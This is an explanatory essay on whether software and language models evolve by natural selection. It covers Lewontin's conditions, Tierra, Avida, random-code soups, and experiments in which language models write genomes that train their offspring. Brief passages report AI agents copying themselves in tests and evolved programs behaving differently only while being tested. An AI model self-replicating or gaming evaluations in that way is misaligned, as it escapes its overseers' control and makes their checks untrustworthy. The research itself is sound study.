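# Natural Selection and Lamarckian Inheritance in Self-Copying Software and AI Systems

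## What natural selection requires of anything that is copied

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because its members differ in heritable ways and some variants leave more copies or offspring than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea in 1858 to explain living species. It is not obviously limited to them, and people have tried it on computers for about as long as computers have existed. John von Neumann was working on a theory of self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, and Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first substantial experiments at Princeton between 1953 and 1956, as Taylor, Dorin and Korb recount in *Digital Genesis* (2015).

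Software today seems a more likely case of evolution. People make millions of copies of it, alter it, and discard the versions they don't like. An AI system can also inherit what its predecessor learned, which organisms mostly cannot do. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Whether any of this is evolution in the biologist's sense depends on whether it meets the requirements of natural selection, which are few.

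### Three conditions and no genes

Most discussions start from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions, which in their now usual form are:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents.
- Differences in reproductive success: some variants leave more offspring than others.

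Lewontin's 1970 wording of the heredity condition required fitness itself to be heritable, which is too strict. Godfrey-Smith (2007) gives a counterexample in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*: if tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer brings any advantage. Lewontin's later versions require only that the traits be heritable.

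Lewontin deliberately left genes off the list. He pointed out that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through Mendelian genes, other parts of the cell or culture. If things with some feature leave more descendants, and those descendants tend to have the feature too, the feature becomes more common, whatever the things are made of. This is why Darwin could make the case for natural selection in 1859 without knowing what a gene was.

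Lewontin's best illustration is an experiment on molecules rather than organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. The enzyme made copies, a few of them faulty, and under some conditions the faulty ones replicated faster and took over the mixture. One mutant could resist a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1; without it, both doubled every minute. The mutant's advantage, like most advantages, existed only in a particular environment.

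Natural selection also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random. Selection can act on changes that already tend towards improvement, although it then explains less of the result. He also sees no deep theoretical difference between natural selection and the artificial selection that breeders practise. The theory therefore still applies to a program when an engineer proposes the changes and a customer picks the winner.

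Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the conditions to AI under the names variation, retention and differential fitness, and expects AI systems to meet all three. Hendrycks counts even a model trained from scratch as retaining something, because developers reuse successful designs and datasets. But selection requires offspring to be more like their own parents than like the rest of the population. If every company trains on much the same data, a new model will resemble every company's old models. Such shared resemblance doesn't meet the condition, which requires one model's descendants to differ from another's.

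Even when all three conditions hold, the population may not change. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of Godfrey-Smith's textbook *Philosophy of Biology*, shows how inheritance can cancel the effect of fitness differences. In its example, a population has two large individuals, of size 2, and two small ones, of size 1. One large parent has one large and one small offspring, and the other has a single large offspring. One small parent has a single small offspring, and the other has none. The large parents have three offspring in total and the small parents have one, but the new generation again has two large and two small individuals.

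An equation that George Price published in 1970 keeps the two effects apart:

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and relative fitness + average change from parent to offspring, weighted by the parent's fitness

Here the first term is +0.25 and the second is −0.25, so they cancel. In simple models of exact copying, the second term is zero. If parents could pass on improvements they had acquired, the second term would be positive, and the average would rise even with no fitness differences.

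### Replicators and interactors

Richard Dawkins described the same process in terms of the thing that gets copied, which he called a "replicator" and defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) lists longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity as the three properties he ascribed to replicators. Longevity is a property of the information rather than the physical object, since no single strand of DNA lasts very long. A replicator can rely on something else to copy it, as a gene relies on the machinery of the cell and a page relies on a photocopier. Selection requires a replicator whose features affect how many copies of it are made. Dawkins called these active replicators, and the word "replicator" is best kept for them.

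A replicator's features usually affect its copying indirectly. A gene for long legs spreads because long-legged wolves catch more prey. Dawkins called the wolf a vehicle, while the philosopher David Hull preferred "interactor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as an entity that "interacts, as a cohesive whole, directly with its environment" and so causes some replicators to be copied more than others. For a chatbot, the replicator is a set of files on a disk, and the interactor is the running assistant. Users keep or abandon the assistant, and their choices determine how many more copies of the files the company makes.

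Godfrey-Smith thinks natural selection does not require replicators. People do not copy themselves, since each child is a new mixture of two parents, yet human populations evolve because children only need to roughly resemble their parents. That seems right for the general theory, but the replicator picture fits software better than it fits people, because computers make exact copies.

### Genotype, phenotype and the weights of a network

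The genotype is the inherited instructions, and the phenotype is the body or behaviour that develops from them. In an ordinary program, the source code corresponds to the genotype, and what the program does when it runs corresponds to the phenotype. A mutation is a change in the instructions, such as a copying error, and recombination mixes the instructions of two parents.

In a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, most of the instructions are numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which determine what the network does with an input. Nobody writes them by hand. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a large body of examples. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that developers usually train language models in at least two stages, an expensive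 pre-training that gives the model broad abilities and a cheaper fine-tuning on selected data. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights further, so the new model is an altered copy of the old one.

In distillation, by contrast, a second network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a first one, the teacher, whose weights stay fixed. In biological terms, the student picks up part of the teacher's phenotype but not its genotype. The two networks can have different designs. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) describes replacing networks of roughly 53 to 111 million weights with one of 8,500. Distillation can also take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones.

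### Fitness and drift, with a worked example

Fitness is predictive only when it means the expected number of viable offspring. An organism with an even chance of having ten offspring or none has a fitness of five, although it will never have exactly five. The actual number can differ from the expected number by luck, and the resulting change in a population is called drift. In his chapter, Godfrey-Smith is a little suspicious of this distinction because lucky events have ordinary causes too, but it is hard to do without.

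Suppose that a network of computers holds 100 copies of a small program: 10 of variant A and 90 of variant B. In each round every copy of A produces three exact copies of itself, every copy of B produces two, and the originals then delete themselves. If p is A's share before a round, its share afterwards is

p′ = 3p / (3p + 2(1 − p))

This is the simplest model of selection, known as the replicator dynamics, with the fitnesses 3 and 2 filled in.

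| Round | Copies of A | Copies of B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 30 | 180 | 14% |
| 2 | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| 3 | 270 | 720 | 27% |
| 4 | 810 | 1,440 | 36% |
| 5 | 2,430 | 2,880 | 46% |
| 6 | 7,290 | 5,760 | 56% |

By round ten, A makes up about 86% of the population. B doubles every round, but its share shrinks because A grows faster. No program in the example has a goal, and nobody prefers A. Drift would matter if the population had started with a single copy of A, because one disk failure in the first round could then have eliminated the fitter variant.

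Counting offspring is not always enough, because the speed of reproduction also matters. In an example from Godfrey-Smith's 2007 paper, every individual of both types splits into two, but one type does so daily and the other every second day. The first type grows by a factor of 2 a day and the second by √2, about 1.41. After ten days, one founder of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and one founder of the slow type has 32, although each parent of either type has two offspring. Software can copy itself at very different speeds, so its fitness is usually best measured per unit of time.

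### Copying, selection and cumulative evolution

A file copied a million times without error is a successful replicator, but it does not evolve, because the copies are identical and selection needs variation to act on. The two programs above do undergo selection, but the only possible result is that A crowds out B, since no third variant will ever appear.

For anything new to arise, fresh variation has to keep coming in, and each round of selection has to build on the last. Godfrey-Smith's chapter explains that mutation and selection together can build things that neither would build alone, because selection changes what mutation is likely to produce next. Suppose a complex trait needs many mutations, and a rare variant, X, has all but one. While X is rare, the last mutation will almost certainly occur in some other variant and do nothing. If X is useful in its own right, selection makes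 it common, and the last mutation can then complete the trait in any of thousands of copies of X.

Engineers use this loop as a tool called a genetic algorithm. In *Data-Driven Optimization of Public Transit Schedule*, Basak, Sun and colleagues (2019) applied it to bus timetables in Nashville, where buses were on time (at most one minute early or five minutes late) at only 57.79% of the checks. Each genotype is a list of whole numbers, the scheduled minutes between consecutive timing stops. The program starts with a population of lists and scores each by simulating how past trips would have gone under it. It then breeds new lists from the good ones, taking some numbers from each of two parents and occasionally changing a number at random. After many rounds, the simulated on-time rate reached 66.24%, or 68.34% when groups of similar months had separate timetables. Basak and colleagues recommend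 a very small mutation rate so that good timetables are copied mostly intact.

That is cumulative evolution in a population whose environment consists of old bus records. Improvement alone, though, is not evidence of natural selection. The same researchers also tried particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a fixed set of candidate timetables and moves each one towards the best that it and the group have found so far. No candidate reproduces or dies out. The method reached 68.93%, slightly better than the genetic algorithm, in much less computing time.

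### More or less Darwinian

Cases like these make a yes-or-no test look crude. Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) replaces it with a matter of degree, as O'Connor (2012) explains in a review, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Populations run from paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures, through minimal ones to marginal ones, and their place depends on several properties at once:

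- how faithfully offspring inherit
- how much variation there is
- how far individuals compete with one another
- how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in a trait bring only small changes in fitness
- how far success depends on an individual's own character and not on its circumstances

Copying has to be highly accurate, but not perfect. If there are too many errors, each generation loses what the last one gained, which biologists call error catastrophe. If there are none, copying produces no new variation for selection to act on, as with the file and its million identical copies.

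The last property is easy to overlook in software. The Nashville timetables have it to a high degree, since every candidate faces the same records and results differ only because of the candidates' own numbers. Commercial products often have less of it. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, but he notes that Internet Explorer owed some of its position to Microsoft preventing users from removing it. To that extent, its spread is weak evidence of the browser's own merits, and selection among browsers was weaker than the market shares suggest.

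O'Connor doubts that single scores can capture these properties. One fitness landscape might be moderately smooth everywhere and another half flat and half jagged. Their average smoothness could be equal, yet populations on them would evolve quite differently. Godfrey-Smith responds by using only "high" and "low" and calling the scheme a heuristic, which O'Connor accepts for big-picture purposes. In software, fidelity at least is easy to measure for exact copies, because a computer can compare a file with its copy bit by bit.

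## Evolution in self-copying computer programs

The Nashville timetables evolved, but a separate program copied them, and nothing that happened to a timetable could change how that program worked. Other researchers have used evolving programs that copy themselves. The copying instructions are then part of the genotype, so they can mutate and are subject to selection like the rest of it.

### Von Neumann's description and Barricelli's numbers

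Von Neumann wanted to know how complicated machines could evolve from simpler ones. As Taylor and colleagues explain, he was looking for self-reproducing machines that could survive some mutations and pass them on. In his solution, as summarized in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), the machine contains a description of itself, which it both interprets as instructions for building its offspring and copies into the offspring. A change in the description therefore affects both the offspring and later generations. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann designed his machine for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to the states of their neighbours, but he died in 1957, before anyone had run the design on a computer.

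Barricelli did run his experiments, and *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) repeated them. His world was a row of 512 cells, because the Princeton machine had only about five kilobytes of memory. Each cell was empty or held a whole number. In every generation, a number n moved n cells to the right, or to the left if it was negative. If it landed where another number had just been, it also made a second copy of itself, at a distance set by that other number. A number on its own therefore moved along the row but could not multiply. When two numbers arrived in the same cell, a collision rule produced a mutation, for example by adding them.

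The numbers formed groups that reproduced as units. Some groups swapped segments, some repaired themselves after damage, and some were parasites that could multiply only near a host. Barricelli later decoded each group's numbers into a strategy for a simple game called TacTix. Groups competing for the same space played each other, the winner reproduced, and the strategies improved.

### Tierra

Tierra is the best-known world of this kind. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes it as an attempt to create life rather than simulate it. Tierra is a simulated computer in which memory serves as living space and processor time serves as energy. The memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a stretch of memory that other programs can read and run but cannot overwrite. The programs take short turns on the processor.

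Ray wrote a single ancestor, 80 instructions long, that could do nothing except reproduce:

1. It finds the markers at its own beginning and end, which are short patterns of instructions.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
3. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
4. It calls its copying routine, which copies the program into the block one instruction at a time.
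5. It splits off the copy, which gets a simulated processor of its own, and goes back to step 3.

A program executes a little over 800 instructions to copy itself, so about 375 programs fill the memory after roughly 400,000 instructions. A routine called the reaper then starts deleting programs to make room for new ones. It tends to delete the oldest first, but a program that keeps making errors is deleted sooner. The simulator causes mutations by flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and occasionally flipping other bits at random.

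Ray decided how to share out processor time but did not list any traits to reward. When every program gets turns of the same length, short programs have an advantage because they finish copying sooner. The first big success was a program of 45 instructions. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. One flipped bit turns the first pattern into the second. A program with this mutation finds the end marker in the middle of its code, so it measures its length as 45 instructions and produces an offspring without the copying routine.

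That offspring cannot copy itself alone, but when it searches for a copying routine near an ordinary program, it finds the neighbour's routine and runs it. Ray called such programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They harmed their hosts only by competing with them. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died off, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey.

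A type of program 79 instructions long then evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasite, but a 51-instruction parasite later got past this resistance in a way Ray did not identify. Other programs, which he called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the hyper-parasite's address and length into the parasite's processor, which then made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. The programs that took over next were only 61 instructions long and could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Cheats of 27 instructions later began to get in between them and take control of the processor.

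Only the ancestor of these programs was written by hand, and the programs met all three of Lewontin's conditions, so they evolved by natural selection. Most of the selection pressure on each program came from the other programs. Parasites also kept the community varied. In runs with mutation switched off, 8 of 20 self-copying size classes survived 30 million instructions, but when Ray added the parasite, 16 classes, including the parasite's own, remained after 35 million.

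### Avida and the evolution of a complex function

Much of the evolution in Tierra produced ways for programs to work with less code. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) asked in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* whether selection could also build something complicated. They used Avida, a platform created by Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Avida's programs copy themselves as Tierra's do, but they can earn extra processor time by performing calculations.

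The experiment rewarded programs for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs' language has only one logical instruction, and EQU needs at least five uses of it in the right arrangement. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions, and it couldn't reproduce.

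Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing. Every newborn program replaced a neighbour or its own parent. A copy of the ancestor contained 0.225 mutations on average, and a run lasted nearly 16,000 ancestral generations. Performing either of the two easiest functions doubled a program's supply of processor time, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. Since the rewards multiplied together, a program that performed all nine functions ran about 33 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

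| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The second row combines 36 different environments, and EQU evolved at least once in each of them. So no particular simpler function was necessary, but some simpler functions had to be rewarded. The populations in the last row never evolved EQU, even though they produced more genotypes than those with all nine rewards, about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million.

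The computer recorded every birth, so the researchers could trace the winners' complete ancestry. In one population, EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step from the ancestor. The program that first performed it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Many of those 35 had previously served other functions. The mutation just before EQU had disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried it. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been a step in the evolution of EQU.

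Lenski and colleagues expected readers to object that they had unfairly favoured the evolution of EQU by rewarding simpler functions from which it could be built. They answered that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, because complex features evolve when the intermediate stages are useful. That seems right as a defence of Darwin, but it is less clear how the argument applies to software in general, because most programs do not run in a place where each partial success brings more processor time.

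### Replicators from random code

Ray and Lenski's group both began with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes in a version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions.

In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random. It joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs the string for a limited number of steps, cuts it in half and returns the halves to the soup. A running program can overwrite itself and its partner. The computer never scores, adds or removes programs, so a replicator can spread only by writing itself over others. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the whole soup, which shrinks far more when it contains many copies of one string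 than when its bytes are random. Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs.

Whether self-copying programs emerge depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, no replicator appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and a modified version of the language still needed 25. Replicators planted by hand often took over, so the difficulty lay in getting the first one.

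Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify one another, and only rarely by chance in random strings. Switching off random mutation made little difference. Replicators took over in only 3 of 1,000 soups of programs run for 128 epochs, compared with 22% of soups seeded with a hand-written replicator.

Part of the same Google team has since corrected this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs a program repeatedly against random partners and checks what survives, so it can recognise a single replicator before it has spread. They measured the average number of programs they had to test before finding the first replicator.

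| Where the programs came from | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because the programs are 64 bytes long, which makes it easier to start copying exactly where the partner begins. Someone who knows the language chose these proportions, and with all values equally likely the soup is still about six times as fast as pure chance. But interaction is clearly not a special mechanism for producing replicators. John Koza had already found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts. Instead, interaction lets replicators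 spread. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far the soup could combine copied pieces into longer ones, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

The first replicator can arise by chance, and selection begins once it has competitors. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens next. They filled 32 separate grids with random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real 8-bit processor, and gave each grid a polynomial to calculate. A program that calculated the right answer for three test inputs was much more likely to meet a partner than one that failed. The meeting did not copy the program, so its own code still had to copy it over the partner.

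The first replicators to spread needed all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of polynomials solved fell as they took over. Selection later improved the copying mechanism itself, when a more compact kind replaced them. It used the processor's block-copy instruction, which takes only a few bytes to set up, and the programs filled the remaining space with code for the polynomials. The compact kind also took over when there was nothing to calculate, because mutations broke it less often, but the takeover took longer.

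Cicala and colleagues penalised programs for running long during the test, but not during reproduction. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that stopped early only in the test. They distinguished the two situations by a value that was usually non-zero in the test and always zero during reproduction.

When the researchers replaced self-copying with built-in, exact copying, the programs solved more of the hard polynomials because they could use all 32 bytes for the task.

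### Does it matter that someone built the world?

People designed all of these worlds, and some of their choices made evolution easier. Ray gave Tierra only 32 instructions and let programs find code by matching patterns rather than by numerical address, because in ordinary machine code almost any mutation is fatal. Lenski and colleagues chose what Avida would reward, which makes it closer to breeding than Tierra is.

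Hintze replies that no known organism reproduces without an environment that does part of the work. Viruses use their host's entire copying machinery, and humans cannot make some of the amino acids they need. If dependence on outside machinery ruled out natural selection, no known organism could evolve by it. This reply is convincing as to whether the process is natural selection. Ray wrote the rules of Tierra, and under them parasites arose that he had not designed and whose form he could not have predicted.

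The objection is stronger against conclusions about other software. The empty SUBLEQ soups and the 50 Avida populations that never evolved EQU show how much depends on the environment. The experiments establish that selection can build new things in code when mutations are often survivable and partial solutions are useful, but they cannot show how many ordinary computing environments meet those conditions.

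### Why novelty runs out

Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organisms for billions of years, but most digital worlds stop doing so. Taylor and colleagues describe a common pattern in which an initial burst of activity is followed by a nearly stable state with no further qualitative change. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) also reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau.

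In long Tierra runs that gave short programs no advantage, the dominant programs stayed at around 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within one or two million more, they jumped to between 400 and 800 instructions, and most populations stayed in that range. Two populations evolved longer programs and soon died out, probably because too few copies of programs that long were free of errors.

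Researchers have no full consensus on how to define open-ended evolution, so it is hard to say what would count as success. Some of the proposed measures make sense only in Avida, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). Growth in size is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of open-ended evolution. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) review a family of models in which patterns compete and a fixed formula gives each one an arbitrary score. Because the formula can score a pattern of any size, a larger pattern with a higher score may always exist. In some versions the patterns do keep growing, but their scores don't represent any ability. Horiguchi and Sayama also found that patterns on large grids could grow uncontrollably, partly because the program chose competitors by picking occupied cells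 at random, which gave larger patterns more chances to compete.

Variety in the environment helps evolution. Barricelli's worlds stopped producing anything new when one collision rule applied everywhere, but kept producing new things for longer when different patches had different rules. When Cicala and colleagues devoted the entire population of 524,288 programs to a single polynomial in each run, evolution solved at most 15 of the 32 polynomials, all of them among the easiest. When they divided the same number of programs among 32 grids and opened 5% of meetings to partners from any grid, evolution solved far more, because solutions to easy polynomials spread and became the starting point for harder ones. Results got worse when they opened half of the meetings.

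Even so, Cicala and colleagues identify the 32-byte program length as a limit on what the programs can do. Small, uniform worlds probably also cause some of the stalling. It is still unknown whether a large, varied world would keep producing novelty indefinitely. Natural selection doesn't require endless novelty, since it may still be removing harmful mutations from a stable population.

### Why computer viruses have evolved so little

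Ray remarked in 1991 that computer viruses could replicate but, fortunately, not evolve. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) knew of no virus that had developed new functions by itself. Attackers released more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, and as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues could tell, people had written all of them. Even so, viruses look like the ideal test of evolution outside the laboratory, because they have copied themselves across the world's computers for decades, their generations are far shorter than those of bacteria, and antivirus software destroys the ones it recognises.

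Computer viruses lack useful variation. A virus normally copies itself exactly, and the rare errors are nearly always fatal. In digital worlds built for research, between several percent and several tens of percent of mutations leave a working program, compared with a fraction of one percent in the machine code of ordinary PCs.

Some computer viruses change with every copy, but only because their designers included code that makes them mutate, as *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024) explains. This mutation engine disguises the virus from scanners that look for known stretches of code, without changing its behaviour. Iliopoulos and colleagues call the result cryptic variation, and argue that selection cannot act on it because every copy behaves the same way. That goes slightly too far, since a scanner may well catch some disguises and miss others. The bigger obstacle is heredity, because a copy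 that escapes the scanner does not pass on its disguise if the engine scrambles each new copy afresh.

Computer viruses as a group have become more sophisticated, with new techniques building on old ones, but programmers invented those techniques and wrote them into new viruses.

There are a few exceptions. Chance damage to an inessential part of CIH, a Windows virus, produced a variant that most scanners missed and that could still replicate. A fault in Microsoft Word created thousands of variants of macro viruses, which are written in the scripting language of documents. Many of these survived because the original code told Word to continue after an error, so a damaged virus could still spread as long as its one copying command remained intact. In both cases, real software could briefly undergo heritable changes without breaking, which Ray had to design Tierra to allow. Iliopoulos and colleagues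 report no case in which such accidents accumulated into a new ability.

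## Whether a language model can reproduce and evolve

Unlike most computer viruses, language models can make inexact copies of themselves that still work. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It writes by picking a piece at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. This random picking, called sampling, sometimes produces mistakes, which the model's copies can inherit as mutations.

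The simplest way for a language model to reproduce is to copy the file that contains its weights, which requires no sampling. AI agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a command line, have already copied themselves in simplified tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Each copy of a weight file is identical to the original, so this kind of reproduction introduces no variation.

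Hintze tested three other ways in which a language model could reproduce, all of which allow some variation.

| How the model reproduces | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights | None | A file copy |
| Training a new model from a genome | A string of text | Sampling errors | Training a small model |
| Copying and mutating the weights | The weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy |
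| Teaching | A string of text and part of the parent's knowledge | Sampling errors | Days of processor time |

### A genome that trains its offspring

A language model normally cannot read its own weights, so it cannot write them out for its offspring. It can, however, write a program that trains a new model. In Hintze's basic design, this program is the genome, and reproduction takes three steps:

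1. An outside program, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genome. The genome writes a second program, the trainer.
2. The box runs the trainer, which builds a network with arbitrary weights and trains it to output the genome in response to the phrase "Let there be life!"
3. The box gives the trained network that phrase and samples its output one byte (roughly one character) at a time. The result is the offspring's genome.

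The offspring inherits none of its parent's weights. The genome has two uses, as in von Neumann's machine. The box runs it as a program, and the network learns it as a text to copy. The box treats every genome alike, and all mutations come from the network's uncertainty about the text it has memorised.

The first genome was 1,791 bytes long and trained a network of about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from each parent. The number of exact copies was 14, 15 and 14 in successive generations. The other 17 offspring all had errors that stopped them from reproducing. In one, the filename for the new network had changed from "offspring.model" to "ox.tering.model", so the box could not find the network.

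Lethal mutations cannot be inherited, so to test heredity Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the network has to copy but the computer ignores. One offspring had "evs." in a comment where its parent had "ever". All 20 of its own offspring inherited the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of those. This is enough to establish heredity in Lewontin's sense.

The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the genome under Hintze's direction, so the ancestor had a designer, as Tierra's did. The box also supplied a great deal, including the programming language, the software for training networks and the sampling. Hintze leaves open how such a replicator could arise without a designer. Hintze also gave nine leading models a description of the box, and five of them wrote a genome whose offspring reproduced too. Two of seven mid-sized models with downloadable weights succeeded, and none of 18 smaller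 ones did.

### How accurate copying has to be

Whether a replicator that gets 28% of its copies wrong is too unreliable to evolve depends on a limit that Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 for long molecules such as RNA.

Let q be the probability of copying one symbol correctly, and let the genome have L symbols. If errors are independent, the share of exact copies is q multiplied by itself L times, or q^L. Now suppose that the best genome, which Eigen called the master sequence, leaves s times as many offspring as its mutants do on average. Only a share q^L of those offspring still have the master sequence. For every offspring that a mutant leaves, the master therefore leaves s × q^L copies of itself. If that number is below 1, the master's share shrinks in every generation, although it is the fittest genome in the population. So it persists only if

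q^L > 1/s

Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on length, which *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) gives in the form

L < ln s / u (approximately)

where u = 1 − q is the error rate per symbol. Beyond this error threshold, selection can no longer preserve the information in the genome. The derivation ignores the occasional mutation that turns a mutant back into the master.

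Of the 60 offspring of Hintze's first genome, 43 (71.7%) were exact copies. If each of the genome's 1,791 bytes has the same independent probability q of being copied correctly, then q^1,791 = 0.717 and q = 0.99981, or about 1.9 errors per 10,000 bytes. *Viruses in astrobiology* gives error rates of 0.01 to 1 per 10,000 nucleotides for RNA viruses and at most one per billion for bacteria. The language model is therefore slightly less accurate per symbol than the most error-prone RNA viruses, although a byte holds more information than a nucleotide.

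The errors are probably not independent. The faulty file name had four wrong letters in a row, presumably because one wrong letter makes the network more likely to get the next one wrong. The figure of 1.9 therefore better describes the rate at which errors begin than the number of wrong bytes.

With 71.7% exact copies, the master must leave at least 1/0.717, or about 1.4, times as many offspring as its mutants to persist. A longer genome requires more accurate copying or a larger advantage. At the same error rate, a master with twice as many offspring as its mutants could maintain a genome of about 3,700 bytes, while one with 10% more offspring could maintain about 510.

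The formula assumes that mutants can live and compete, but no mutant of the first genome was viable. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) distinguish the two cases in *Quasispecies Made Simple*. In an error catastrophe, a genotype that is less fit but less often harmed by mutations displaces the fittest one, and the population survives. If all mutations are lethal, no mutant can displace the fittest genotype, but the population goes extinct if parents average less than one viable offspring each. The first genome would need 1.4 offspring per parent to avoid extinction. It had 20, of which about 14 were viable, so it was in no danger.

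Eigen's model also assumes an infinitely large population. In a finite one, chance will eventually eliminate the master even when the error rate is below the threshold. But *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011), which applies the threshold to evolving programs, explains that this takes several orders of magnitude longer on average once the error rate drops below the threshold. The threshold is therefore still a useful guide for finite populations.

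The limit created a paradox for the first living things. Without error correction, their genomes could have had only about 100 to 1,000 symbols. According to *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), such a genome was too short to encode the machinery for correcting errors, and it could not grow longer without that machinery. Hintze's replicators largely avoid the paradox because the computer supplies the machinery. Changing a single number in the trainer can make copying much more accurate.

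### Selection for better copying

To test whether selection would make such changes, Hintze deliberately built a poor replicator. Its genome had 2,750 bytes, and 48 lines of simple arithmetic set the network's size and how it trained. A mutation in one of these lines could change the training slightly without breaking the program. The ancestor trained too slowly to memorise its genome well, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies, which works out at nearly three errors per copy.

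The population had room for 100 organisms. Each organism could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations. It used some of them for its own training and produced one offspring for each trillion left over. The box then drew the next generation at random from all the offspring, without scoring them on accuracy or anything else. But an organism that copied itself badly produced offspring that could not develop.

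The ancestor produced 24 offspring, of which an average of about 1.3 would be exact copies, so its lineage started close to extinction. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms were viable. Then copying improved quickly, and by generation 16 an average of 92% of an organism's offspring were exact copies. All 88 viable organisms in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations.

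| Generation | Genome | Operations spent on training | Exact copies among offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ancestor | 15.6 trillion | 2 of 24 |
| 2 | Slightly larger network | 18.5 trillion | 12 of 21 |
| 3 | The same, with faster learning | 14.5 trillion | 21 of 25 |

Both mutations deleted a line break, which fused two lines of arithmetic into a nonsensical line that the program skipped. The first mutation made training take more compute, so its carrier had fewer offspring than the ancestor, but far more of them worked.

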